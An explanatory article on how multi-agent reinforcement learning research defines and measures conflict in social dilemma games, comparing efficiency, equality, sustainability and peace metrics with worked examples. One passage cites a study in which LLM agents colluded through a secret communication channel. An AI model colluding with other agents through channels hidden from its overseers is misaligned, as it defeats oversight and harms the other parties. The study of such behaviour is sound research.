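# How multi-agent reinforcement learning measures conflict in social dilemma games

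## Social dilemma games and two definitions of conflict

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer agents that learn at the same time in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The agent learns this rule by trial and error, usually as the weights of a neural network.

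Researchers use multi-agent reinforcement learning to study social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. A typical experiment puts a few agents on a small grid with apples to pick and, often, a beam to fire at other players. The researchers report how much the group collected, how evenly it was shared, and how much the agents fought. Conflict in these results can mean that the group ends up with less than it could have had or that its members spend effort on hurting one another, and either can happen without the other.

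### The game and its payoffs

The formal setting is a partially observed Markov game. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where every agent stands and which apples are on the map. At each time step, every agent gets its own partial view of the state and picks an action. Each agent then receives its own reward, and the world moves to a new state. The game is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and the agents' current actions. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games in which an agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. It has eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing the beam and standing still.

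Agent $i$ learns to maximise its expected long-term payoff,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \dots\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward it receives at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At Leibo and colleagues' default of 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. The value of $V_i$ depends on the starting state and on everybody's policies together, since what one agent earns depends on what the others do.

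With only two players, one state and two actions, the game becomes a matrix game. The standard social dilemma has four payoffs: R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma with Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

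| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A matrix game is a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy these inequalities:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

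In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have both greed and fear as motives to defect. In Chicken they have only greed, and in the Stag Hunt they have only fear, because defecting is merely the safe choice against an unreliable partner.

### Cooperation as a property of a policy

A fishing crew never makes one choice between cooperating and defecting. It makes thousands of small ones, over months, seeing only part of what the other boats do and reacting to what it sees. Leibo and colleagues therefore moved the labels "cooperate" and "defect" from single actions to whole policies. Their definition of a sequential social dilemma works in four steps:

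1. Choose a behavioural measure that gives every policy a number, such as its aggressiveness $\alpha(\pi)$.
2. Set two thresholds. Policies with $\alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c$ are cooperative and policies with $\alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d$ are defecting. Anything in between belongs to neither set.
3. Play the policies against each other from a given starting state and average the payoffs. Two cooperators give R, two defectors P, and the mixed pairing gives S and T.
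4. Check the inequalities. If they hold for some state, the Markov game together with the two sets of policies is a sequential social dilemma.

The thresholds exist because cooperativeness in such games is a matter of degree. The measure changes with the game. For Gathering, an apple-picking game, Leibo and colleagues used the beam-use rate, which is the number of beam actions divided by the time in which both agents are in play. For Wolfpack, a hunting game, they used two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so a "defector" is a wolf that hunts alone. In practice, they sorted policies into the two sets by training conditions. They used policies trained where apples were plentiful or removal was brief as cooperators, and policies trained in harsher settings as defectors.

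The definition has a behavioural part and a payoff part. In Gathering, agents are labelled "defectors" for zapping often, and only the last step tests whether this leaves anyone worse off. The blogger TurnTrout objected to this use of a behavioural measure and proposed a test based only on payoffs, in which an action is a defection if it raises the actor's payoff and lowers a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. To apply this test, one would choose a joint strategy without zapping as the baseline and count the departures from it that meet both conditions. TurnTrout concedes that someone still has to choose the baseline.

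A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoff of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. As in the matrix, players must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when they cooperate alone among defectors. Defectors must also get more than cooperators when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. In the paper's Harvest game, a cooperator is an agent that the experimenters have prevented from picking apples in sparse patches, so an agent's use of the beam doesn't affect how it is classified.

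Later definitions depend more on the group's total reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, require the sum of rewards to rise whenever one agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others do. This is stricter than the 2017 inequalities. If P in the matrix above rises from 1 to 2.5, those inequalities all still hold, but one agent switching from mutual defection to cooperation lowers the sum from 5 to 4. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the price of anarchy, commonly the best attainable sum divided by the sum at the worst Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone). A game counts as a dilemma whenever this ratio exceeds 1. With P at 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma above has a ratio of 6 divided by 2, or 3.

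### Avoidable welfare loss

The first definition of conflict depends only on the outcome. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on future AI systems with general abilities, Clifton defines costly conflict as inefficiency ex post, meaning that there is another outcome that all the agents prefer to the one they got. A war that both sides would rather have skipped fits this definition even if one country had good reason to bet that its opponent would back down. Clifton's taxonomy of causes includes private information, an inability to commit, and miscoordination. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the classic commitment problem, because both prisoners would sign a binding contract to cooperate if they could.

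*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict in nearly the same way, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the agents' interests are neither identical nor wholly opposed. An outcome is off the frontier, or Pareto-inefficient, when another feasible outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. Clifton's definition is slightly stricter because it requires every agent to prefer the alternative. Wars and lawsuits qualify as conflict, and so does the depletion of a fishery by its users, even without any open hostility between them. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people often use "conflict" more narrowly.

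Clifton admits that this broad definition of conflict as inefficiency does not pick out the particularly bad conflicts. It also applies regardless of why the agents fell short. Two half-trained networks that bump into walls and miss most of the apples end up off the frontier, but it would be odd to call that a fight. The definition can exclude cases where one agent harms another. If an agent whose payoff rises as its rival's falls gets its way, there may be no outcome that both would prefer. There is then no costly conflict under Clifton's definition, however much damage the rival has taken.

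### Pareto inefficiency and the sum of payoffs

Most papers in this field report the sum or average of payoffs. A fall in the sum does not always mean avoidable welfare loss, because an outcome can have a sum below the maximum and still be Pareto-efficient. Every Pareto-inefficient outcome does have a sum below the maximum, since some alternative gives at least one agent more and no agent less.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the column player defects while the row player keeps cooperating, the payoffs go from (3, 3) to (0, 4) and their sum drops from 6 to 4. TurnTrout uses this move as an example of defection. Yet (0, 4) is efficient, because no other cell of the matrix makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Only (1, 1) is inefficient. Extremely unequal splits can also be efficient, even if one finds them appalling. If two agents share an orchard of 100 apples and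 one takes them all, the split (100, 0) has the same sum as (50, 50), and the other agent can gain only at the first one's expense.

The gap between the two definitions would narrow if agents could transfer reward to one another, because everyone could then gain by eliminating a shortfall in the sum. Starting from (0, 4), for example, they could switch to mutual cooperation at (3, 3) and have the row player transfer 1.5 to the column player, leaving both better off at (1.5, 4.5). The eight actions in Leibo and colleagues' games include no such transfer.

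The verdict can also depend on whether one looks at a single step or at an episode of a thousand. Suppose the players take turns, receiving (4, 0) in one round and (0, 4) in the next. Each round is efficient taken alone, but each player averages 2, where mutual cooperation would have given 3. The inequality 2R > T + S guarantees that taking turns in this way gives a lower average payoff than mutual cooperation.

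### Costly harm

The second definition is based on what the agents do to each other. Economists who study war and litigation use a version of it. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as two or more parties paying for inputs that work against each other, whereas partners in production would combine theirs. These inputs include weapons, lawyers and lobbyists, so an arms race is a conflict even if nobody fires. In their simplest model, side A spends $g_a$, side B spends $g_b$, and A wins with probability $g_a/(g_a+g_b)$.

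When two sides compete for a prize worth 100 and each spends 1, they have even odds and each expects a net payoff of 49. If both spend 10, still with even odds, each expects 40. If one spends 10 and the other spends 1, the higher spender expects about 81 and the other about 8. These four payoffs satisfy all the social dilemma inequalities, including greed and fear. When both sides spend 10, costly harm and avoidable welfare loss occur together, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing. When only one side spends 10, its spending is just as adversarial, but the outcome is Pareto efficient among these four.

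The definition of conflict in Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011), *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, also required that the inputs bring no benefit to third parties. This condition excluded sports, where the audience enjoys the effort. Skaperdas and Vaidya keep it only for what they call pure conflict. The difference matters for apple games with more than two players, because a shot that stops one agent from stripping the orchard may help all the others. Under the 2011 definition, such a shot would not count as conflict.

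Biologists classify social acts by their effects on the actor and the recipient. *War and peace*, a paper on social interactions in infections, gives the usual four categories: mutual benefit, altruism, selfishness (the actor gains, the recipient loses) and spite (both lose). Selfishness and spite can be hard to tell apart because the distinction depends on which effects on the actor are counted. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) count the total effect on the actor's own fitness. Harming a neighbour reduces competition, and if the actor gains more from this than it loses by acting, the harm is selfish. They argue that some behaviours, such as holding a larger territory than an animal needs, were wrongly classified as spite because earlier models left out this "feedback benefit" to the actor.

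Firing on a rival for apples is a close parallel. Suppose two agents would each collect 20 apples in peace. One of them spends time aiming and firing when it could have picked 2 apples, then picks 5 extra while the rival is out of play. It finishes with 23 apples and the rival with 14. The act cost the attacker 2 apples but left it with a net gain of 3, and Patel and colleagues would call it selfish. If only a net loss counted as a cost, hardly any attack that agents learn would be costly, because an agent trained on its own reward has little reason to keep doing something that loses reward overall. For these games, it is more useful to define the cost as what the agent gives up to carry out the act, whether or not it earns that back.

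What an agent gives up to harm another varies between games. Gathering gives no reward or penalty for a hit, so an agent that fires loses a time step it could have spent collecting apples. In some later games, it also loses reward directly. Leibo and colleagues use the term "conflict-cost" for the length of time a player stays out of the game after a hit, which is a loss to the victim. Picking an apple also deprives the others of it, but the picker is rewarded at once and makes no such sacrifice. Over-harvesting is therefore selfish in the biologists' sense without being costly harm.

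Whether the (23, 14) outcome is also an avoidable welfare loss depends on which outcomes count as feasible. Compared with (20, 20) it is not, because the shooter came out ahead. But if no shot had been fired and the rival had left 5 apples for the other agent, the outcome would have been (25, 15), which is better for both. The matrix has only four outcomes, but a Markov game has as many as all possible combinations of policies can produce, and no one has a complete list. Willis and colleagues therefore train agents on the group's total reward and use what those agents achieve as the standard of full cooperation. This gives a benchmark for the total reward but does not identify the Pareto frontier.

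The usual metrics don't fit neatly under either definition. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), which extends the 2017 definition to agents with unequal payoffs, describes efficiency as total reward per step and peace as the degree to which policies show defecting behaviour. Peace is computed from how many agents are not in time-out, so a wolf that hunts alone or a greedy harvester could defect repeatedly without lowering it. Total reward can fall because agents shot at each other, because they ate the last apple, or because a network learned badly. Each metric therefore needs to be checked in each game to see whether a change in it reflects a change in conflict under either definition.

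## The metrics, their formulas and a worked example

A researcher who trains a single agent can track its progress with one number, the reward it collects. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argued in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that no single number can do this for a group of agents whose interests partly clash. They proposed four metrics: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Later papers have used some or all of these, and several have changed the definitions.

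Perolat and colleagues designed the four metrics for their commons game. Apples in the game regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare never regrows. Agents can fire a time-out beam, which removes anyone it hits from play for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change the shooter's or the victim's reward.

### The formulas

An episode has $N$ agents and lasts $T$ steps. Agent $i$ receives reward $r^i_t$ at step $t$, and its return $R^i$ is the sum of these rewards, without the discounting that the agents use when they learn.

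Efficiency, also called the utilitarian metric or collective return, is

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right].$$

This is the reward that the whole group collects per time step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over episodes and has nothing to do with equality, which has the plain letter $E$:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{2N\,R_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|.$$

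Here $R_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the agents' returns, and $\Delta$ is the sum of the gaps between the returns of every pair of agents, counting each pair twice. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics. When all returns are the same, $\Delta$ is 0 and $E$ is 1.

Sustainability is about timing:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right].$$

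$S$ is the mean, across agents, of the average time step at which each agent received a positive reward. It is low if a group strips the orchard early and then finds nothing to eat.

Peace is

$$P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{agent-steps in time-out}}{T}\right],$$

where an agent-step is one agent's presence or absence at one time step. The fraction is the average number of agents in time-out. Subtracting it from $N$ gives the average number in play, so $P$ runs from 0 to $N$.

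Written as a formula, the beam-use rate of Leibo and colleagues is

$$\text{beam-use rate} = \frac{\text{number of beam actions}}{\text{number of steps with both agents in play}}.$$

It measures how readily a policy fires when there is someone to fire at.

### Four episodes

Suppose two agents play for 1,000 steps in an orchard that can yield at most 100 apples. Each apple is worth 1, and the agents could in principle reach any split of the 100. Here are four ways the episode might go:

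- In episode A, the agents share peacefully. Each picks 50 apples at an even pace.
- In episode B, one agent tags the other whenever it comes near the apples. The shooter picks all 100 at an even pace. The rival gets none and spends 500 steps in time-out.
- In episode C, nobody fires, but the agents strip the orchard within 200 steps. They end up with 20 apples each.
- In episode D, the agents keep tagging each other. Each spends 500 steps in time-out and picks 20 apples, spread over the whole episode.

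| Episode | Returns | U | E | S | P | Avoidable welfare loss | Costly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharing | 50, 50 | 0.10 | 1 | about 500 | 2 | no | no |
| B: monopoly | 100, 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | undefined | 1.5 | no | yes |
| C: depletion | 20, 20 | 0.04 | 1 | about 100 | 2 | yes | no |
| D: mutual tagging | 20, 20 | 0.04 | 1 | about 500 | 1 | yes | yes |

For equality in B, the gap of 100 appears twice in the double sum, which gives 200. The divisor is 2 × 2 × 100 = 400, so $E$ is 1 − 200/400 = 0.5. For peace in D, the two agents spend a total of 1,000 agent-steps in time-out over 1,000 steps. On average one agent is in time-out, so $P$ is 2 − 1 = 1.

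C and D are avoidable welfare losses because both agents got 20 apples when both could have had 50. B is as unequal as it can be but still Pareto-efficient. B and D contain costly harm because the shooters give up picking time to chase and aim.

No single metric distinguishes all four episodes. U is lower in C and D, where welfare is lost, but is the same for sharing (A) and monopoly (B). P drops below 2 in B and D, where agents are harmed, but is the same for sharing and depletion (C). E is below 1 only in B, and stays at 1, its maximum, in D, even though the two agents spend half the episode knocking each other out of the game. S is low only in C.

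U and P together distinguish the four. But we can read a U of 0.04 as a welfare loss only if we know that the orchard could have yielded 100 apples. If it could have yielded only 40, C and D would both be efficient. The formula for U doesn't include the maximum yield, so someone has to supply it separately.

### Collective return and the size of the group

Perolat and colleagues describe U in their text as an "average over players", but their formula adds up the returns of all players and divides by the number of time steps, so U grows with the number of players. If each agent picks 50 apples in 1,000 steps, U is 0.60 for a group of twelve and 0.10 for a group of two, although each agent is equally well off in both groups.

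A fixed supply of apples leads to the opposite mistake. Ten agents who share 100 apples have the same U as two agents who share 100, but the ten get only 10 apples each. The return per agent is safer for comparing groups of different sizes.

Papers also differ on whether to divide by time. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) defines U as the sum of all rewards, without dividing by time. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines collective return the same way. By that definition, episode A has a U of 100. Not dividing is harmless within one paper, where all episodes usually have the same length, but it makes numbers from different papers look a thousand times further apart than they are.

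### Equality: the floor and the negative returns

One might expect an E of 0 when one agent takes everything. Suppose that agent's return is $R$ and the others get nothing. It differs by $R$ from each of the $N-1$ others, and the double sum counts each gap twice, so the Gini coefficient is

$$\frac{2(N-1)R}{2NR} = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

E is then $1/N$, its minimum when all returns are non-negative. This minimum is 0.5 with two agents and 0.1 with ten. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) applies the Gini coefficient to the workload of two foraging robots and correctly gives the coefficient's maximum as 0.5.

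By the same algebra, if $k$ of the $N$ agents split everything equally and the rest get nothing, E is $k/N$. An E of 0.5 therefore means that one agent gets everything in a group of two, but in a group of ten it could mean that five agents share everything equally.

The minimum of E is above 0 and depends on the number of players, which is easy to overlook. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) takes E from Perolat and colleagues, with the same divisor, but gives its range as 0 to 1. A secret communication channel lowered E from 0.741 to 0.595 in the game Liar's Bar and from 0.937 to 0.670 in Cleanup. A value of 0.595 would be close to the minimum with two players, but with ten it would be about as unequal as six agents splitting everything equally and the other four getting nothing.

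*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) removes the floor on E by dividing by $2(N-1)$ instead of $2N$. It states that an E of 0 means one agent monopolises all the rewards, which is correct for its own formula. In episode B, the fraction becomes $200 / (2 \times 1 \times 100) = 1$, so E is 0, whereas the original formula gives 0.5.

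When there are two agents, halving their values and adding 0.5 converts them to the original scale. In one of their Cleanup experiments, two agents trained on the group's average reward had an E of 0.06, which is 0.53 on the original scale. Both values mean that one agent received nearly all the reward, but a reader who didn't check the divisor might take 0.53 for moderate equality.

Negative returns cause worse trouble. In some games, agents lose reward when they fire or when someone hits them, and an agent can finish the episode below zero. With two agents the original formula simplifies to

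$$E = 1 - \frac{|R^1 - R^2|}{2(R^1 + R^2)}.$$

If the returns are 10 and −8, the gap is 18 and the total is 2, so E is 1 − 18/4 = −3.5. If they are 5 and −15, the gap is 20 and the total is −10, so E is 1 − 20/(−20) = 2, which is higher than the value of 1 for perfect equality. When the total is negative, the fraction is negative too, so a wider gap raises E.

E can take extreme values when the returns sum to nearly zero. Returns of 10 and −9.9 give an E of −98.5, and one such episode can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones in an average. Negative values do appear in published results, including those in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026). Wei and colleagues also give the range of their version as 0 to 1, but all their methods had negative returns early in training in Cleanup because the untrained agents kept firing the punishment beam.

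*Voluntary Collusion* avoids the problem by adding up each player's score over the whole experiment and ensuring that the inputs are non-negative. E can then be computed once from the pooled returns, or computed for each episode and averaged, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose two agents take turns collecting all the reward, with returns of (100, 0) in one episode and (0, 100) in the next. Each episode has an E of 0.5, but the pooled returns are equal and have an E of 1. Perolat and colleagues' formula for E doesn't settle which method to use, because it contains no average over episodes, unlike their formulas for U, S and P. *Voluntary Collusion* computed E both ways, and the conditions ranked in the same order.

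### Sustainability and the timing of rewards

In episode B the rival never receives a positive reward, so it has no time steps to average, and both its $t^i$ and S are undefined. A program that reports S anyway gives about 500 if it leaves the rival out and about 250 if it enters a zero for the rival's $t^i$. The lower value makes the episode look halfway to depletion, although the apples lasted to the end.

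Agents who collect evenly throughout an episode have an S of about half its length, so a good result in a 1,000-step episode is 500, not 1,000. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes this easier to see by using the average share of the episode that has passed when an agent collects an apple, so that even collection gives 0.5. The selfish agents in its Harvest game reached only 0.1, which matches episode C, where agents collect apples at step 100 on average.

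Eccles and colleagues' wording also changes the average from one over agents, which Perolat and colleagues use, to one over apples. Suppose one agent picks 99 apples at an average step of 100, and the other picks a single apple at step 900. The average over agents is 500, the same as for a perfectly steady harvest. The average over apples is 108, or about 0.11 of the episode, which describes an orchard that was nearly bare by step 200 much better. The version based on apples is also defined in episode B.

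S also doesn't depend on how much the agents collect. A group that picks nothing until the last hundred steps and then collects ten apples has an S of around 950. In Gallego's version of Gathering, a simple learning algorithm had a slightly higher S than the best policies (508 against 503), though it collected about a sixth as much. S can also be low without depletion. Apples in that game regrow on a fixed timer, so the agents can't permanently deplete them, but the first policies from one language model had an average S of 299. S is best read alongside U and the game's regrowth rule.

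### Shots, hits and time removed

When an agent fires its beam in these games, it may hit another agent, and a hit may remove the victim for a period set by the designers. Removal takes one hit in the commons game and two in Gathering. The beam-use rate is based on how often agents fire, and P is based on how long victims stay out.

In episode B, with Gathering's two-hit rule and a time-out of 25 steps, the shooter has to tag its rival 20 times to keep it out for 500 steps, which takes 40 accurate shots. The table below varies one thing at a time.

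| Variant of episode B | Shots | Tags | Steps in time-out | P | Beam-use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shot hits | 40 | 20 | 500 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 40 more shots, all misses | 80 | 20 | 500 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Every shot hits, time-out of 10 steps | 40 | 20 | 200 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| Every shot misses | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |

The second row has twice as many shots as the first but the same P, because a missed shot removes nobody. Under the two-hit rule, a single hit without a second doesn't change P either. In the third row the agents behave exactly as in the first, and P rises from 1.5 to 1.8 only because the time-out is shorter. A difference in P between two games with different time-outs therefore partly reflects their rules. A researcher who knows the time-out can still calculate the number of tags from P. In the first row, an average of 0.5 agents are absent, which over 1,000 steps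 makes 500 steps of absence, or 20 tags of 25 steps each.

The last row has a beam-use rate of 0.04 but no victim. Some shots like these come from the random actions agents take while learning. Leibo and colleagues had their agents act at random with a probability that fell to 0.1 over training. With eight possible actions, an agent exploring at that final rate would fire about 12 times in 1,000 steps by chance.

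The beam-use rate also depends on the time both agents spend in play, which tagging shortens. This is why the rate falls from 0.08 to 0.05 in the third row, although the shooter fires just as often. The effect is much larger in episode D. An agent in time-out can't fire, so the two agents can only be out together if they tag each other on the same step. If this happens every time, they are both out for 500 steps and both in play for the other 500, and each has a beam-use rate of 40/500, or 0.08. If it happens for only 4 of each agent's 20 removals, they are both out for 100 steps, only one is in play for 800, and both are in play for the remaining 100, so the rate is 40/100, or 0.4.

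D's shots, tags, returns and P are all unchanged, but its beam-use rate is five times as high. As the removals overlap less, the rate's denominator approaches zero. This matters because Leibo and colleagues found that two aggressive agents in Gathering typically take turns tagging each other. The rate also has no obvious extension to larger groups, where "both agents in play" could mean all of them, at least two of them, or anyone within range.

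P does not capture threats. If the rival in episode B learns to stay away from the apples, the shooter can stop firing. P then returns to 2 and the beam-use rate falls to zero, while the returns stay at 100 and 0. P is also the same whether one agent is out for 500 steps or two agents are out for 250 each. If the beam takes away reward without removing anyone, P stays at its maximum however much the agents fire.

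A lower P also does not mean the group is worse off. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues saw P fall late in training while U and S rose.

### Which metrics papers still report

By 2023, researchers had adopted some of the four metrics more widely than others. In their review, Du and colleagues found that researchers studying mixed-motive games agreed that collective return matters but had little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness. They list three later works that use both sustainability and equality. Their list of metrics doesn't include peace or the beam-use rate. The closest metric is the likelihood of zapping, which one team used to check the sanctioning mechanism in its own method. Most papers in the review introduced measures for a particular game, such as the amount of waste cleared or the share of coins that agents collected in their own colour.

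One likely reason for the declining use of the peace metric, P, is that several of these works use games where the beam fines its target instead of sending it into time-out, so there are no time-outs for P to count. Eccles and colleagues, for example, plot collective return, sustainability and equality for a version of Harvest in which agents fine each other.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still evaluate their policies on all four metrics, including peace. However, the second paper defines peace as the proportion of time steps in which agents are not tagged. This could mean the share of agent-steps outside time-out, which is 0.75 in episode B, or the share of steps at which nobody is in time-out, which is 0.5. Under the original definition, the value is 1.5.

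These differences add up. Here is episode B once more, scored with Perolat and colleagues' definitions and with some of the variants.

| Metric | Original definition | Value | Variant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | total reward divided by time | 0.10 | total reward (Altmann and colleagues, Du and colleagues) | 100 |
| E | divisor $2N$ | 0.5 | divisor $2(N-1)$ (Wei and colleagues) | 0 |
| S | average step, by agent | undefined | share of episode passed, by apple (Eccles and colleagues) | about 0.5 |
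| P | average number of agents in play | 1.5 | proportion of time not tagged (*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*) | 0.75 or 0.5 |

Other papers omit some of the metrics. Wei and colleagues keep U and E but replace the other two with the amount of work that the agents put into the public good and how evenly they divide it, which is computed in the same way as their E. This evenness measure was 0 when one of two agents did all the cleaning in Cleanup. Gallego gives formulas for all four metrics and feeds them to the language models that write the policies, but the main results table has columns only for U, E and S.

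*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) bases its main comparison on the total number of apples and the Gini index, and reports other metrics in an appendix. Episodes C and D both have 40 apples and a Gini index of 0, even though no agent fires a shot in C and each agent spends half the episode in time-out in D.

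## Gathering: counting shots

The beam-use rate comes from Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built to study whether learning agents would start fighting over food. Two agents share a small map with apples. An agent that moves onto an apple gets a reward of 1, and the apple disappears for a fixed number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the map for a fixed time. A hit carries no reward or penalty for either agent, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

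Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 weights if the layers are fully connected. Each agent treated its rival as a part of the environment whose behaviour slowly changed, and did not reason about the rival's learning.

### Scarcity and removal time

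Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and compared their beam-use rates (shots per step with both agents in play). Agents fired more when apples were slow to return and when tagged agents stayed out for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the beam-use rate, the rate almost always rose.

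Both effects make sense for an agent rewarded only for collecting apples. When apples come back slowly, every apple the rival takes is one fewer for the shooter, but when they come back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains the shooter nothing. Aiming the two hits takes the same effort whether the rival then disappears for 5 steps or 100, so a longer removal gives the shooter more time alone with the apples.

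Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", which is confusing because one would expect a high cost of conflict to discourage fighting. A longer removal hurts the victim and benefits the shooter. The experimenters also set the removal time before the game starts, so a game can have a high "conflict-cost" and, if nobody shoots, no conflict under either definition.

Part of the pattern may also come from the formula. Longer removals shorten the time both agents are in play, so the same number of stray shots gives a higher beam-use rate. This probably can't account for the whole difference between settings, but it could exaggerate it.

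### Estimating the payoff matrix

A high beam-use rate does not establish that anyone ends up worse off. To find out, Leibo and colleagues estimated what peaceful and aggressive policies earn against each other:

1. They took "cooperators" trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and "defectors" trained with scarce apples and long removals.
2. They chose a respawn time and a removal time for the test game.
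3. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each player and matched them against each other, one episode at a time.
4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells of a payoff matrix, as estimates of R, P, T and S.
5. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled, and did the same for every other combination of respawn and removal times.
6. They calculated greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) for each matrix and classified the game.

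Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed encourages aggression because an agent that removes its rival has a chance to take all the apples. Fear also encourages it, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

In these settings, mutual shooting is both costly harm and an avoidable welfare loss, because both agents would have earned more with peaceful policies. One-sided shooting is also costly harm, but it is Pareto-efficient among these four outcomes, because the shooter would earn less in any of the other three.

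Other settings were not dilemmas. In some, R was no higher than P, so two aggressive agents did at least as well as two peaceful ones. A high shot count in these settings does not indicate that the agents would have done better with the peaceful policies. In others, there was neither greed nor fear. Mutual shooting could still leave both agents worse off, but a selfish agent would have no reason to shoot, whatever its rival did.

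One weakness of this method is that the policies play in settings they didn't train in. A "cooperator" tested in a barren game learned to pick apples where they were plentiful. If it is bad at finding scarce ones, R will be too low for reasons unrelated to the beam. Running the same aggressive policies with the beam switched off would have helped to separate the effect of foraging skill from that of the beam.

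Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* by keeping the game fixed and changing the agents' rewards. In their version, apples came back after 40 steps and a tagged agent stayed out for 20. They trained defectors on their own reward alone, and cooperators on their own reward plus half of the other agent's. They then blended the two policies in different proportions and played the blends against each other. The total reward rose when both agents were more cooperative, but each agent earned more by being less cooperative itself. They therefore found the same dilemma with a different learning algorithm, and without using shots to decide which agents were defectors.

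### One beam-use rate, many losses

Even where shooting lowers everyone's payoff, the beam-use rate doesn't measure by how much. For example, in a simplified version of Gathering, an agent can pick at most one apple every four steps. A fight lasts five steps, during which the winner fires two shots and neither agent picks any apples. The loser then disappears for the removal time, and the next fight begins as soon as it returns. Two aggressive agents take turns winning, and an aggressive agent always beats a peaceful one.

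The table shows how many apples one agent collects in 1,000 steps. The loss is the difference between R and P as a share of R.

| Apples supplied per step | Removal time | R | P | T | S | Loss from mutual shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 100 | 83 | 167 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 190 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 200 | 119 | 238 | 0 | 40% |
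| 0.5 | 100 | 250 | 119 | 238 | 0 | 52% |

When both agents are aggressive, each fires two shots for every ten steps they spend in play together, so each agent's beam-use rate is 0.2 in every row. The loss, however, ranges from 5% to 52%.

At a supply of 0.2, one agent can pick all the apples by itself, and the only waste is the time spent fighting. Longer removals encourage shooting but reduce this waste. With a 5-step removal, attacking a peaceful rival gains nothing. With a 100-step removal, it nearly doubles the attacker's harvest, but fights are so rare that mutual shooting reduces each agent's harvest by only 5%.

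At a supply of 0.4, a lone agent can't pick all the apples while its rival is away. At 0.5, there are enough apples for both agents to pick at full speed. Attacking a peaceful rival then lowers the attacker's own harvest from 250 to 238, so fear is the only remaining motive to attack.

Real agents don't fight on such a strict schedule, and their beam-use rates did change with the settings. But readers can't work out the loss from a beam-use rate alone. They also need to know how fast the apples return, how fast one agent can pick them, and how long a removal lasts.

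### Wolfpack: defection without an attack

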